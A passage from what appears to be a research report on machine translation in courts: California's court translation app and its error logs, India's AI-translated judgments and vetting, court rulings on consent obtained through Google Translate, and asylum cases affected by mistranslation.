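### A deadline the driver probably couldn't meet

Another conversation from December 10, 2021 shows how several small errors can affect the outcome of a visit. The visitor had a citation for driving without a licence, and the clerk offered extra time to get one. The visitor typed their answers, so speech recognition was not used on their side of the conversation.

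The visitor explained that they couldn't get a licence because of a DUI, which they spelled "diguay", roughly as it sounds in English. The app did not recognise the word and left it untranslated. The visitor added "Asta después de 3 meses", which was misspelled but meant "not until after three months". The app translated this for the clerk as "Up after 3 months".

Nothing in the clerk's replies suggests that they understood either point. The app transcribed their request for the licence as "by 1:17 this date". The clerk was presumably reading out a date, but in the Spanish translation, the visitor had to bring the licence before 1:17 on that date. If the clerk had said "1/17", meaning January 17, the deadline was less than six weeks away, and the visitor had just said that they needed three months.

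The visitor answered "Si voy a tramitarla", leaving the accent off "sí". With the accent, the sentence means "Yes, I'm going to apply for it", but the app translated it as "If I am going to process it". In their last message, the visitor said they would try to have the licence by "that date", so they evidently understood that there was a deadline, even if they weren't sure when it was.

The visitor probably got a deadline they couldn't meet, and might then have had to return and ask for another extension. In a different conversation that morning, a clerk told someone who had already had two free extensions that another would cost $30. The log ends before the outcome. A clerk who understood about the DUI might have given the same extension, but would at least have known that the date was too early.

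### What court staff thought of the app

For its 2025 presentation, the National Center for State Courts surveyed the 28 participating courts and received 15 responses from 11 of them. The respondents were managers, clerks, court executives and IT staff. The center also held focus groups with five courts and visited three.

Staff thought the app worked well for short, simple exchanges. Everyone in the focus groups valued being able to help a visitor immediately when no bilingual colleague was available. They also described devices that wouldn't connect, sessions that timed out, and visitors who were confused by the app or reluctant to use it. The center found that the app had difficulty transcribing what visitors said and handling legal terms, long messages, and conversations about more than one person or issue.

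An undated staff survey that the advocates obtained had similar results. Its 18 respondents gave the app's accuracy a median rating of 7.5, apparently out of 10. One of the two perfect scores came from someone who had not yet used the app. A respondent in Lassen County wrote that it "completely butchers the transcription/translation" when visitors speak, but does much better when they type. Another, in Yolo County, praised it for giving access to people staff could not otherwise have communicated with.

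These ratings are good evidence about convenience but weak evidence about accuracy. Neither survey asked the visitors, and staff used the app because they didn't speak the visitor's language, so they could notice nonsense but not a fluent mistranslation.

The undated survey also shows that staff used the app for more than simple questions. Ten of the 18 respondents used it for eviction cases and five for criminal ones. San Benito County kept it available for emergencies in the courtroom, although the Judicial Council had designed it for use outside the courtroom. Seven respondents who had used the app said they had received a legal question that needed a human interpreter.

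This was predictable, since the scripts for the 2020 test included a parent seeking custody and a frightened tenant whose building manager was threatening her. A clerk can't tell whether a conversation will be simple until the visitor has explained the problem, and by then both of them are relying on the app.

Still, the alternative to the app was not always a good interpreter. California Rural Legal Assistance reports that a court office in Yuba County gave a Dari-speaking survivor of domestic violence an English form and told her to fill it in with Google Translate. In Santa Barbara County, staff told speakers of Mixteco, an indigenous Mexican language, to bring their own interpreters to the self-help centre. An imperfect app is better than nothing for directions or opening hours, but a phone interpreter would have been safer for a restraining order. A ten-minute call cost about $10 to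 $20 at the 2017 prices.

### Only Spanish had expert review

According to the 2025 presentation, an expert reviewed all of the app's Spanish conversations to help improve it. The advocates write that only some of the Spanish conversations were reviewed, and none in other languages. The presentation doesn't mention any review of conversations in other languages.

Reviewing Spanish first made sense because it was the most used language, but it meant less supervision for the other foreign languages. The working group had not tested any of those languages, and none had a customised model, so there was less evidence that their translations were accurate.

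A reviewer might have found errors like those in a series of Lao messages from September 2021. The log shows no replies from a clerk, so someone may just have been trying out the app. The app translated one message as "I want to eat my knees". The speaker had almost certainly said that they wanted to eat rice, which is the usual way to say in Lao that one wants a meal. The Lao words for "rice" and "knee" differ only in tone. The app translated another message as "Where is the heart ball?" and, on the next attempt, produced "Where is your home?"

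Even in Spanish, a review could not correct what a visitor had already been told, only improve later conversations. It is unclear how much, if at all, those conversations improved, since the presentation gives no date for the customised model and no before-and-after measurements.

Full training for staff also came late, after the app had been in use for four years. Minutes of an August 2025 meeting of the Judicial Council of California (2025) record that the training was complete and available to the courts, which were still called "pilot courts". Until then, staff had video demonstrations and regular meetings with the project team.

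### How common were the errors?

The published logs aren't enough to determine what went wrong. The advocates requested records from the Judicial Council and 13 county courts, beginning in December 2023, and selected exchanges that supported their argument. They don't report how many conversations they read. In at least three of their examples, the clerk seems to have understood the visitor, or corrected the mistake, within a minute.

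The app often translated the surrounding messages correctly. It accurately translated a message telling a Chinese speaker to bring all their paperwork to a hearing, and another telling a Spanish speaker that the judge's decision would arrive by mail in about three weeks. When a German visitor mistyped "eine Strafe" as "wine strafe", the app still gave the clerk the translation "I have to pay a fine".

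The examples are also old. All but one of the examples with dates come from the app's first seven months. Speech recognition and translation have improved a lot since then, and Google has begun adding its Gemini language model to Google Translate. A model that can use the whole conversation should be less likely to write "reduce a fever" when the subject is a fine.

On the other hand, people reading a log will miss some errors. If the app changed "fifteen" to "fifty" or one name to another, the text would look normal, and only a recording of the conversation could reveal the mistake. The true error rate could therefore be higher than a careful reader would estimate.

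The 2020 working group had recommended the kind of study that could have settled the question. Five years later, the presentation to the council's language access subcommittee reported what staff thought of the app but gave no error rate.

### The end of the app

The service ended on April 24, 2026, according to a California Courts notice on the app's former website. The notice gives no reason. The advocates didn't publish their findings until August, so the publicity can't have caused the closure, although the courts had known about the records requests for more than two years.

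In California Rural Legal Assistance's *Advocates warn about California courts testing unproven technologies on vulnerable residents* (2026), advocacy groups called for an investigation before the courts sign any new contracts for automated translation or interpreting. They also want all machine translation to have safeguards like those in California's rules on generative AI, which require court staff to verify the AI's output.

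Their main demand is that a qualified person review and approve every machine translation before a court user sees it. A court could do this for documents. Orange County already employs certified translators to check the output of its separate document system, according to the National Center for State Courts' *Navigating AI in court translation*. At the counter, the rule would effectively ban apps like the CA Courts Translator, because anyone qualified to approve each sentence as it was spoken could interpret the conversation themselves.

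## How reliable are India's AI-translated judgments?

India's courts have published well over 100,000 translated judgments, most of them in Hindi or Punjabi, but nobody appears to have published a measurement of their accuracy. The Supreme Court's software writes a draft, and a retired judicial officer, translator or advocate is supposed to correct it before publication, which is the kind of human review that the Californian groups asked for. The courts haven't reported how many errors the reviewers find or miss, and the best-known error comes from a judge's anecdote.

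### From machine draft to published judgment

The Supreme Court introduced the software, called SUVAS (Supreme Court Vidhik Anuvaad Software), on November 26, 2019. "Vidhik anuvaad" is Hindi for "legal translation". The Rajya Sabha's *Mobile application to read Supreme Court Judgments* (2019), a record of proceedings in the upper house of parliament, lists the first nine languages as Assamese, Bengali, Hindi, Kannada, Marathi, Odia, Tamil, Telugu and Urdu. The law minister credited the National Informatics Centre, the government's IT agency, with a crucial role in building the software.

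The court began with 14 kinds of case, including labour, rent, family and criminal matters. In some of these, litigants are often poorer people who don't read English well, according to the Supreme Court Observer's *The Supreme Court's Translation Project is Slowing to a Halt*.

SUVAS can also translate into English. In ThePrint's *Supreme Court will now translate daily orders and judgments into 9 languages*, officials said the need for AI tools arose from criminal appeals by poor defendants, which the court couldn't hear until someone had translated the police and trial court papers.

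The software drafts translations of English judgments, and "vetters" correct them. The Supreme Court pays vetters 100 rupees (about $1.20 at the time) per page of the English original, according to the Ministry of Law and Justice's *Use of AI for Translation of Judicial Proceedings* (2024). Committees of judges at the Supreme Court and the High Courts supervise the work. The ministry told parliament in *Use of local language in courts* (2024) that the High Courts upload translations after vetting.

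The Allahabad High Court (2026), which serves Uttar Pradesh, India's most populous state, advertised for vetters in July. Retired judicial officers, advocates who practise at the court and non-practising law graduates could apply. They needed no qualification in translation, but had to pass a test on two judgments, one civil and one criminal. The court pays one rupee per English word, so vetters earn three times the Supreme Court's rate for a 300-word page.

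Both courts pay by volume, which rewards speed. A vetter who reads only the Hindi will finish sooner than one who compares every sentence with the English, but will miss any mistranslation that reads well. The Allahabad court can review a vetter's place on the panel "based on overall performance", but its notice includes no method for detecting someone who approves drafts too quickly.

The software's developers have added "incremental training" and "interactive translation", according to LatestLaws' *Law minister speaks about the functioning of SUVAS application*. Incremental training usually means training a system further on new examples, such as vetters' corrections. In interactive translation, the software typically revises its suggestions while a person edits. If SUVAS does train on vetted judgments, any mistakes the vetters leave in become part of its training data.

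### How many judgments?

The Supreme Court translated only 31 judgments from March 2020 to October 2021, four of them into Hindi, according to the Supreme Court Observer. The number of translations rose sharply in 2023, when D.Y. Chandrachud, then Chief Justice, was promoting the translation project.

The table shows the number of translated Supreme Court judgments online, where a judgment translated into five languages counts five times. The first row comes from the Supreme Court Observer's *SC Releases 1,268 Translated Judgments on Republic Day 2023* (2023), the second from a record of the Parliament of India, and the others from the ministry's two replies in late 2024.

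| Date | Hindi | All other languages |
|---|---|---|
| January 2023 | 2,106 | 177 |
| December 2023 | 21,908 | 9,276 |
| September 2024 | 36,302 | 37,661 |
| December 2024 | 36,324 | 42,765 |

By late 2024, the Hindi translations probably covered nearly all the judgments on the court's portal, which held 34,015 judgments in January 2023. That would explain why the Hindi total almost stopped growing. In September 2024, Punjabi accounted for 21,183 translations, more than half of those into languages other than Hindi.

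The High Courts had also translated 30,944 of their own judgments by September 2024, but not necessarily with AI. In *AI in the Judicial System* (2025), the ministry listed 14 High Courts using AI to translate judgments in March 2025. The list leaves out the Punjab and Haryana High Court, which had translated more of its own judgments (9,365) than any other. Either people translated those judgments without AI or the list is incomplete. The official totals therefore include an unknown number of translations that began as machine drafts.

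The Allahabad High Court's collection of translated judgments has since grown fastest. It had 8,338 by September 2024 and more than 82,000 by May 2026, according to LiveLaw's *Allahabad High Court Publishes Hindi Translations Of 'Cawnpore Bomb Blast Case'* (2026). LawChakra's *Major Legal Reform* reports that the court used to translate only judgments marked for the law reports, but in March 2026 it added all other final judgments of at least three pages. The total reached 100,000 in October, according to LiveLaw's *Allahabad High Court Makes 1 Lakh Judgments Available In Hindi* (2026).

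That is up to 18,000 judgments in less than five months, or about 125 a day. If a careful check takes two hours, checking 125 judgments takes 250 hours, a day's work for about 30 people. A court could employ that many, but with fewer it would have to rush the checks or delay publication.

Some states fund translation separately. Andhra Pradesh allocated 82.7 million rupees (about $1 million) to it in 2023, according to the Andhra Pradesh High Court's *Annual Report 2025* (2025), and the court uses both AI and advocates to translate. The Supreme Court had no separate fund for translation in December 2024.

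### Why "leave granted" became a holiday

Justice K.V. Viswanathan of the Supreme Court once used AI to see how his first judgment there would read in Hindi. The judgment opened with "leave granted", as many of the court's judgments do. The AI translated this as "chutti swikriti", roughly "holiday approved", according to Bar and Bench's *'Leave granted' became 'Chutti swikriti'* (2026).

In this context, "leave" means permission to appeal. A litigant asks for it in a special leave petition, which the judges can dismiss without giving reasons. If they grant leave, the petition becomes a full appeal and they have to give a reasoned judgment.

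Translation software favours probable wording, and outside the law, "leave" next to "granted" usually means time off work. The legal meaning would be much more likely if "special leave petition" appeared in the same sentence. But "Leave granted" is often a complete sentence, so a system that translates one sentence at a time has no other context to use.

Training on judgments should fix most of these errors, because so many judgments open with the phrase. Some ambiguity would remain, since the court also hears employment disputes in which "leave" means time off. But a language model that processes the whole judgment at once should rarely make the mistake.

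The anecdote is weak evidence of how accurate published translations are. Bar and Bench reported it in September 2026, but Viswanathan had already told it in court in August 2024, so the error is at least two years old. According to Desi Kaanoon's *Supreme Court Highlights Errors Of Artificial Intelligence*, he said he was using AI himself, and the reports don't identify the software as SUVAS. A vetter with legal training would probably have corrected the phrase. But the phrase has been mistranslated in more than one way. LawChakra's *'Leave Granted' Becomes 'Chutti Sweekaar'* reported that Justice B.R. Gavai, who was sitting with Viswanathan in 2024, added that it also comes out as "avkaash sweekrit", or "vacation approved".

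The harm from this error depends on the document. At the start of a judgment, "leave granted" is a formality, and the reader can still find the result at the end. In a short order that only grants leave, those words are the whole decision, so a litigant who reads "holiday approved" doesn't learn that the Supreme Court will hear the appeal. In 2020 the court planned to provide AI translations of such daily orders to litigants who asked for them.

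The phrase is at least odd enough to make a reader question it, but the Mizo word for "troublemaker", which Singh and colleagues found in place of "accused", is not.

### What would 90% accuracy mean?

In 2020 a Supreme Court official told ThePrint that the court was testing its tools to reach more than 90% accuracy, and that people would deal with the remaining 10%. The official didn't define accuracy. The table shows three possible meanings.

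| What 90% could measure | What it would allow |
|---|---|
| Words translated correctly | About two wrong words in a 22-word sentence |
| Sentences translated correctly | Ten faulty sentences in a judgment of 100 sentences |
| Judgments free of errors | 10,000 faulty judgments out of 100,000 |

The first would be a very low standard. If each word had an independent 10% chance of being wrong, only about one in ten 22-word sentences would be entirely right. The third would be very hard to meet for a long document. "90%" could also be an average expert rating, which would be higher than the 84.67 points the best system received in the 2025 Hindi test. None of these measures would show how many errors were critical.

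Leaving 10% to people is also difficult because the software doesn't reliably mark which 10% is wrong, so someone has to compare the entire translation with the English. *Analyzing the Endeavours of the Supreme Court of India* suggests colouring a system's less certain output yellow or red in court transcripts, which could also help vetters of translations. But the paper warns that readers may then pay less attention to high-confidence text, which may still contain errors.

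Neither the court nor the government appears to have published a result against the 2020 target. The ministry's replies to parliament give the number of translations but not the number of errors. In March 2025 the ministry named translation accuracy and the need for manual verification among the main challenges of using AI in courts. When asked about impact assessments, it replied that the Supreme Court had not conducted any. The Press Information Bureau's *From Digitisation to Intelligence* (2026), a government briefing, says committees of judges oversee "quality and constitutional accuracy" but gives no figure for either.

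In 2020 the court also had no standard test. *MILPaC*, published in 2023, reported no known earlier benchmark for legal translation into Indian languages. The Hindi tests from 2025 don't establish how reliable the translated judgments are, because they didn't identify SUVAS among the systems tested and they scored raw output, which should be worse than vetted text.

If the courts have kept the machine drafts, they can already compare them with the vetted versions and count how often vetters corrected a party, a date or a missing "not". This would count only the errors that vetters caught. To estimate how many they missed, a second person would have to check a sample of published judgments against the English originals. The Supreme Court was drafting rules on AI in July 2026, according to Outlook India's *Supreme Court's AI Rules Explained* (2026), and could use them to ask for both figures.

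### Does the disclaimer make errors harmless?

In 2020 the Supreme Court didn't want to publish translations with a disclaimer. "We want it to be authentic before it is made public," an official told ThePrint. Courts later did use disclaimers. Bar and Bench reported that when the Delhi High Court began publishing SUVAS translations in Hindi, it added a notice that litigants may use them only to understand the judgment in their own language. Under the notice, only the English version is authentic and governs how officials carry out the judgment.

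The notice limits the damage from translation errors. If the English text gives a tenant 50 days to leave a flat and the Hindi translation gives 15, the tenant still legally has 50. The notice also prevents a dispute over which of two official texts prevails. An imperfect translation may be better than none, since only about 10% of Indians are comfortable reading English, according to *MILPaC*.

But errors can still do harm, because the people who most need the translation can't check it against the English original. The tenant in the example might move out five weeks early. It would be worse if the English gave 15 days and the Hindi gave 50, because a tenant who trusted the Hindi would miss the deadline, and under the disclaimer the tenant bears the risk of the court's mistake. A lawyer could catch either error, but one aim of the translations was to make litigants less dependent on lawyers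 to follow their own cases.

The ministry reported in November 2024 that the Supreme Court had asked the High Courts to publicise the English and translated judgments so that police, revenue officials, other government departments, bar associations and law colleges can use them. This is hard to reconcile with the Delhi notice, which restricts the translations to litigants. If a police officer applies a mistranslated judgment, the error can affect people who have never seen either version.

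Judges take small errors seriously when they rely on a translation themselves. LiveLaw reported two examples from the Supreme Court in 2025, without attributing either poor translation to AI. In one, the bench objected to a lawyer's translation that used "re-establishment" for "reinstated", and refused to make any order until the head of the association of lawyers who file cases there had seen the translation (*Supreme Court Flags 'Horrendous' Translations, Says AoRs Must Act Responsibly*). In the other, the bench wrote that every word and comma matters (*Supreme Court Deplores Poor English Translation Of Trial Court Judgment*).

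*Analyzing the Endeavours of the Supreme Court of India* describes how two members of the Supreme Court's staff lost their jobs over an even smaller change. Someone had removed the word "not" from the court's order in a case involving the businessman Anil Ambani. A missing "not" in a Hindi translation would mislead its reader just as badly, but under the disclaimer the error would have no legal effect.

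Indian law already provides for court-authorized translations, but only into English. Four High Courts, including Allahabad's, may use Hindi as well as English in their proceedings. When one of them gives a judgment in Hindi, it must issue an English translation under its own authority. People who read only Hindi have no equivalent guarantee when the judgment is in English.

### Which languages are missing

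The Supreme Court uses AI to translate judgments into 18 languages, according to the Ministry of Law and Justice's *Use of AI in Supreme Court Case Management* (2025). Sixteen are among the 22 languages recognised in the constitution's Eighth Schedule. The other two are Garo and Khasi, from the northeastern state of Meghalaya.

The six scheduled languages left out are Bodo, Dogri, Maithili, Manipuri, Sanskrit and Sindhi. Maithili alone had more than 13 million speakers in the 2011 census. Mizo is also missing. It is not a scheduled language, but the court can add such languages, as it did with Garo and Khasi.

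For several languages, coverage is little more than nominal. The table shows how many Supreme Court judgments were available in September 2024.

| Language | Translated judgments |
|---|---|
| Hindi | 36,302 |
| Santali | 31 |
| Konkani | 16 |
| Garo | 7 |
| Khasi | 3 |
| Kashmiri | 1 |

Meghalaya's High Court had translated another six of its own judgments into Garo and five into Khasi, but it isn't among the 14 High Courts the ministry listed as using AI. With so few examples, it is unclear whether SUVAS can produce a usable draft in either language or whether people did most of the translating.

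Lack of training data is probably part of the reason. Bodo and Dogri are in the lowest of six classes on the 2020 scale of digital resources. But Kashmiri and Gujarati are both in the second-lowest class, and 2,305 Supreme Court judgments had been translated into Gujarati and only one into Kashmiri. Local effort evidently matters too, since the Manipur High Court had translated 83 of its own judgments into Manipuri, which isn't on the Supreme Court's list.

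Vetting is also likely to be harder in smaller languages, which have fewer speakers with legal training, so the drafts that need the most correction may have the fewest people to correct them. Hindi still gets priority. In September 2026 the Supreme Court launched a public information service, Jan Soochna Seva, in Hindi, with other languages to follow in phases, according to Business Standard's *SC launches Hindi information service 'Jan Soochna Seva' on Hindi Diwas* (2026).

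## How have judges treated evidence translated by a machine?

Judges ask whether machine translation worked on the occasion in dispute, and their answer depends on what records survive and whether anyone objects. They have seldom decided whether it is reliable in general. In six American cases where police used a translation app to ask for consent to a search, courts found the consent valid in three and invalid in three. In a British asylum appeal, a witness had translated a letter with ChatGPT, and nobody argued that the letter deserved less weight for that reason. Translators also describe asylum claims that failed because software changed a pronoun or mistook one word for another, but their accounts don't come from published judgments.

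### A letter with a chatbot's offer at the end

On October 5, 2026, the First-tier Tribunal, which hears British immigration appeals, decided *AA v Secretary of State for the Home Department*, an appeal against the refusal of a protection claim. A witness, YR, had written a letter certifying that the appellant belonged to the Muslim Brotherhood, and said the two had been politically active together in Egypt. *AA v SOSHD*, a barrister's commentary (Lee, 2026), quotes the judge's comments on the translation.

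YR first said that he had written the letter with someone's help and that his daughter had translated it. The judge then noticed that the letter ended with an offer to put it into "a formal affidavit format" or "more neutral wording", which looked like the end of a chatbot's reply. YR now explained that he had written the letter in Arabic, translated it with ChatGPT and asked his daughter to check that the two versions meant the same thing.

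The judge called it "unfortunate" that the tribunal, rather than the solicitors who filed the letter, had to notice this. But the opposing representative argued that YR had described more political involvement than the appellant had, not that the translation weakened the evidence. The decision therefore doesn't establish that a ChatGPT translation deserves full weight, and First-tier decisions don't bind other judges.

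The daughter's check was better than none, but a careful comparison should have caught a sentence that presumably was not in the Arabic. The chatbot's offer of other wording also suggests it may have done more than translate. A language model can polish a text while translating it, which may make a hesitant witness sound certain.

Live testimony can make up for some of this. didlaw's *Did the use of ChatGPT AI to draft a witness statement* describes a British employment tribunal case in which a Greek-speaking claimant had drafted a statement with ChatGPT. The tribunal recalled the claimant to testify in Greek through an interpreter, and was satisfied that this tested the evidence adequately. YR also testified in person. A court can't test a letter this way if its author is missing or dead.

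### When "search" becomes "look for"

The difference between searching a car and searching for a car mattered in *United States v. Cruz-Zamora* (2018), a decision of the U.S. District Court for the District of Kansas. English uses "search" for both, but in Spanish "registrar" can mean to look through something, as police do, while "buscar" means to look for something.

On September 21, 2017, a state trooper stopped Omar Cruz-Zamora because his car's registration was suspended. Cruz-Zamora spoke very little English, so the trooper typed questions into Google Translate on a laptop, and Cruz-Zamora read the Spanish from the screen. The trooper testified that he typed "Can I search the car" or "Can I search your car", and that Cruz-Zamora replied "yeah, yeah go". The trooper searched the car and found about 14 pounds of methamphetamine and cocaine.

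American police can search a car without a warrant if the driver consents, but the prosecution has to prove that the consent was clear, specific and voluntary. Google Translate translated the trooper's question as "¿Puedo buscar el auto?", which means "Can I look for the car?" Two professional interpreters testified that this was a literal translation but not what a Spanish speaker would say to ask to search a car. Cruz-Zamora would have had to guess what the trooper meant.

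The missing record of the trooper's questions mattered as much as the verb. His camera had captured the spoken answers, but nobody had kept the typed questions or their translations, so the court couldn't tell what Cruz-Zamora had said yes to. Just before saying yes, Cruz-Zamora had told the trooper that he didn't understand. One interpreter counted nine such moments during the stop. The court ruled that the prosecution had not proved consent and excluded the drugs from evidence.

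The prosecution also argued that the trooper had relied on Google Translate in good faith, and that someone who speaks no Spanish can't check a human interpreter's work either. The court accepted that an officer might reasonably use the app to ask for a name or destination, but not to obtain consent to an otherwise illegal search, especially when the officer had more reliable options.

### Why other courts ruled differently

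The table shows the results of the six cases. A court can find the consent invalid and still admit the evidence if police had another legal ground for the search.

| Case | Was the consent valid? | Did the court admit the evidence? |
|---|---|---|
| Salas Antuna (Texas, 2017) | Yes | Yes |
| Cruz-Zamora (Kansas, 2018) | No | No |
| Mendez-Bernal (Georgia, 2020) | Yes | Yes |
| Ramirez-Mendoza (Pennsylvania, 2021) | No | Yes |
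| Carmenates (Pennsylvania, 2021) | No | No |
| Ceja-Torres (Kentucky, 2025) | Yes | Yes |

In Salas Antuna, a Texas trooper asked "¿Puedo buscar?", using the same verb as the Kansas trooper. But he had first asked "Can I look? Can I search?" in English and pointed to his eyes, as Grosdidier (2019) recounts in *Google Translate Might Not Always be the Best Way*. The driver then opened the trunk, which was better evidence of understanding than a "yes". The court called the Spanish legally imprecise but upheld the search. In Mendez-Bernal, a certified translation of the conversation showed the court that the driver had agreed.

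Even when a translation app uses the correct verb, a court may not find that consent was valid. In *United States of America v. Brenda Ramirez-Mendoza* (2021), from the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Pennsylvania, an officer said into a translation app on his phone that he "would like to search the car to make sure, okay?" The app appears to have used "registrar", but the prosecution offered no evidence that the word means "to search", and the court refused to assume that it does.

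The prosecution had a transcript by an FBI linguist but never called the linguist to testify, so the court wouldn't presume that this human translation was accurate either. Even if the court had accepted the transcript, it would not have established valid consent. In the linguist's version, the app had turned the officer's request into a statement beginning "I like to search the car", which the court considered more coercive than a question.

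The same app had translated the job of the driver's boyfriend, a truck driver, as "is a trailer". The court concluded that an app can be useful for basic conversation and still fail when an officer asks for consent. It admitted the evidence, a large package of fentanyl, because the officer had enough other grounds to suspect drug trafficking, including the driver's false identification.

In *United States v. Javier Alejandro Ceja-Torres* (2025), the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Sixth Circuit reached the opposite conclusion. A trooper typed direct questions into Google Translate, and the driver answered in English and nodded when the trooper asked to search the car. The court saw no sign of confusion and no evidence of a mistranslation. The driver's lawyers had submitted screenshots in which the app translated "search" as the Spanish word for "register", but the court called this concern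 hypothetical.

That Spanish word is presumably "registrar", which has both meanings, so the translation that the lawyers cited as bad may have been correct. "Registrar" is probably also the word that the Pennsylvania prosecutors failed to explain. In either case, an interpreter could have quickly resolved the confusion.

The Sixth Circuit's ruling is weak evidence that the app translated well. The court viewed the evidence in the light most favourable to the prosecution and could reject the trial court's findings only if they were clearly wrong. It also marked the opinion as not for publication, which limits its value as a precedent.

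Both Pennsylvania courts noted that the officers had a safer option. The Ramirez-Mendoza court said the apparent "gold standard" was an accurately translated consent form that the driver reads and signs. In Carmenates, the trooper had Spanish forms in his vehicle but didn't use them, according to *The Scariest AI Interpreting and Translation True Stories* (rpstranslations, 2026), an interpreter's blog post. The app translated one of the driver's answers as a jumble about a bear, a girl and a suitcase. A form can also contain mistakes, but it preserves the exact words the driver saw.

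### Why asylum claims are exposed

Asylum seekers often can't obtain documents or witnesses from the country they fled, so the decision may depend on whether a judge believes them. Judges compare the applicant's interviews, written statement and testimony, and may treat differences as signs that the story is false. A mistranslated pronoun can change who seems to have been present at an event, and a mistranslated date can make the order of events seem impossible.

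Courts don't always accept mistranslation as an explanation for inconsistent evidence. In an American case published by FindLaw, an applicant named Demchig gave a written declaration and oral testimony that differed on who had attended certain meetings and whether he had resigned or been fired. He said the declaration was mistranslated. The appeals court rejected this explanation because he had had several chances to correct the declaration with his lawyer and had lied about preparing it himself.

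Nothing in that ruling indicates that a machine did the translation, but its reasoning would be harsh on someone who had used a translation app. Applicants who can't read English won't find a translation error unless someone reads the statement back to them in their own language.

Human interpreters can also create inconsistencies. Shehadeh (2026) relays a practitioner's account of an applicant who told the same story at two hearings but seemed coherent at one and inconsistent at the other. The official record attributed the inconsistency to the applicant, although only the interpreter had changed.

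### What translators and asylum seekers report

*AI translation is jeopardizing Afghan asylum claims* (Rest of World, 2023) reports the best-known machine translation case, described by Uma Mirkhail, a translator with Respond Crisis Translation, which works with asylum seekers. In 2020, Mirkhail was helping a Pashto-speaking woman whose asylum claim a US court had denied. The woman had said in interviews that she went through a particular event alone, but her written statement suggested that other people were with her. Mirkhail went over the documents and found that an automated tool had changed "I" to "we".

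Mirkhail saw the documents, so this is first-hand evidence of the error. The evidence that the error caused the denial is weaker, because the judge's decision isn't public.

Retellings have changed the details. In *Translation technology jeopardizes Afghan asylum-seekers* (PBS News Hour, 2023), an unnamed translator described a "recent" case with the same pronoun error and result, but in Dari. It may be a different case or the same one misremembered. The AI Incident Database's *AI translation is jeopardizing Afghan asylum claims* names US Citizenship and Immigration Services as the tool's user, but Rest of World didn't report who had used it. Who used it matters because an applicant's own lawyer could have had the statement checked before filing it.

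A statistic may have changed in a similar way. Muhammed Yaseen, another of the group's translators, told Rest of World that if people relied on machines, he would expect at least 40% of asylum decisions for Afghans to be wrong. Context, a news site, later reported that the group's founder said a translator had estimated that 40% of his Afghan cases had run into problems because of machine translation. If this is the same figure, a prediction was later repeated as an estimate of past cases.

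Context also interviewed a Brazilian asylum seeker under the pseudonym Carlos. He can't read, so he dictated his asylum application to a translation app on a tablet while in immigration detention in California. His translator says the app got the names of his city and state wrong and reversed sentences. She infers that these errors led to the rejection of his first attempts to get out of detention. Portuguese is a well-resourced language, so translation errors like these aren't limited to languages like Pashto.

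In another case, a survivor of domestic violence described abuse by "mi jefe", a colloquial term for "my father". Software translated it literally as "my boss", making domestic abuse look like workplace abuse. Respond Crisis Translation's *The Guardian on Respond's language rights interventions* reports that the survivor was initially denied asylum but won it after human translators stepped in.

Nearly all of these accounts come from one organisation, which refuses to use machine translation and tends to see cases that have already gone wrong. The accounts show that such errors happen, but not how often. Most predate the current language models. However, the organisation still wrote in 2025, in Taraaz and Respond Crisis Translation's *Lost in AI mistranslation*, that mistranslations often lead to denials.

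### How judges handle a disputed translation

In British immigration appeals, the judge asks whether a document "can be regarded as reliable", a test the Upper Tribunal confirmed in *QC (Verification of Documents; Mibanga Duty)* (2021). A translation error can count against a document even if the original is correct.

In *UI-2026-000335* (2026), a Lebanese man relied on an arrest warrant to show that he was in danger. The English translation had a name wrong, and the note of the hearing records the answer "The English is wrong, but Arabic is correct". The First-tier judge nevertheless found the translations unsafe to rely on. The man had only a copy of the warrant, sent over WhatsApp, and the Upper Tribunal held that the judge could take the absence of the original into account. The Home Office had also objected that the translation didn't come from a certified British service.

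Submitting several translations can also hurt an applicant's case. In another Upper Tribunal case, the applicant submitted three sets of translations of documents from Bangladesh, and the First-tier judge gave them no weight because the translations were inconsistent. Neither decision attributes the disputed translations to a machine. But two apps rarely produce identical wording, so an applicant who files both versions as a precaution could create discrepancies that an opponent can use.

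Courts can correct a mistranslation if someone proves it in time. In *SZTFQ v Minister for Immigration and Border Protection* (2017), the Federal Court of Australia allowed an appeal over the mistranslation of an asylum seeker's evidence to a tribunal. The tribunal had doubted his credibility. Such a challenge requires a record of the original words and someone who can compare them with the translation.

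### Errors that never reach a judgment

The reported cases can't show how often machine translation misleads a court, because every search in the table turned up evidence that a defendant wanted to exclude. A driver who misunderstood the app but had nothing illegal in the car would have had no evidence to suppress, so that misunderstanding would not appear in these cases.

Errors are also hard to notice. If the chatbot's offer had not been left in YR's letter, the tribunal would have had only his first account, that his daughter was the translator. An error that removes a contradiction from a statement may also go unchallenged, because it helps the applicant and the other side sees nothing odd.

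Translation errors also affect decisions outside court. According to Rest of World, ProPublica reported in 2019 that US immigration officers had instructions to use Google Translate to vet asylum applicants' social media accounts. An applicant may never learn what translation the officer read. In 2017, Israeli police arrested a Palestinian construction worker after Facebook translated his "good morning" as "attack them". They released him when the mistake came to light, and his original Arabic post was still available to check the translation against.

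A case in Bhopal, India, may show whether police keep the original of a statement they translate by machine. Police there used ChatGPT to translate a Tanzanian student's allegations of rape into Hindi and arrested two people, according to Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT Enters Bhopal Rape Probe* (2026). It is unclear from the reports whether anyone independently checked the translation. The court can have her statement translated again if the police kept it in her own words. If they kept only the Hindi, a discrepancy with her testimony could count against her, and nobody could show that the software had caused it.

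## Does a model reach the same legal conclusion when the language changes, and why might it not?

It depends on the model, and probably on whether the question says which law applies. In a 2026 test on Swiss referendums, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 gave the same answer in all four national languages on 97.9% of votes, but a model from the French company Mistral did so on only 50.0%. When a question names no country, models often infer one from the language and apply that country's rules. No published test appears to show whether changing the language would change the criminal sentence or asylum decision a current model recommends.

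### When the answer should change

Swiss federal statutes have equal force in German, French and Italian. A tenant in Geneva who asks a model in French about a federal notice period should get the same answer as a tenant in Zurich who asks in German. When answers to the same question conflict on a settled point of law, at least one is wrong. Cross-lingual divergence is a change in a model's answer, reasoning or willingness to answer that is caused by the language alone.

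A tenant in Munich also asks in German, but German law applies there, so the right answer may differ. The answer should depend on the governing law, and language is only a rough guide to which law governs.

According to *Perspectives on Cross-Lingual Consistency in LLMs for Medical Questions* (2026), some medical researchers treat any difference between a model's answers in different languages as an error, while others expect answers to adapt to the patient's cultural setting. In law, it is easier to tell which differences are errors, because a question can name the law that applies.

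### Do models keep countries apart?

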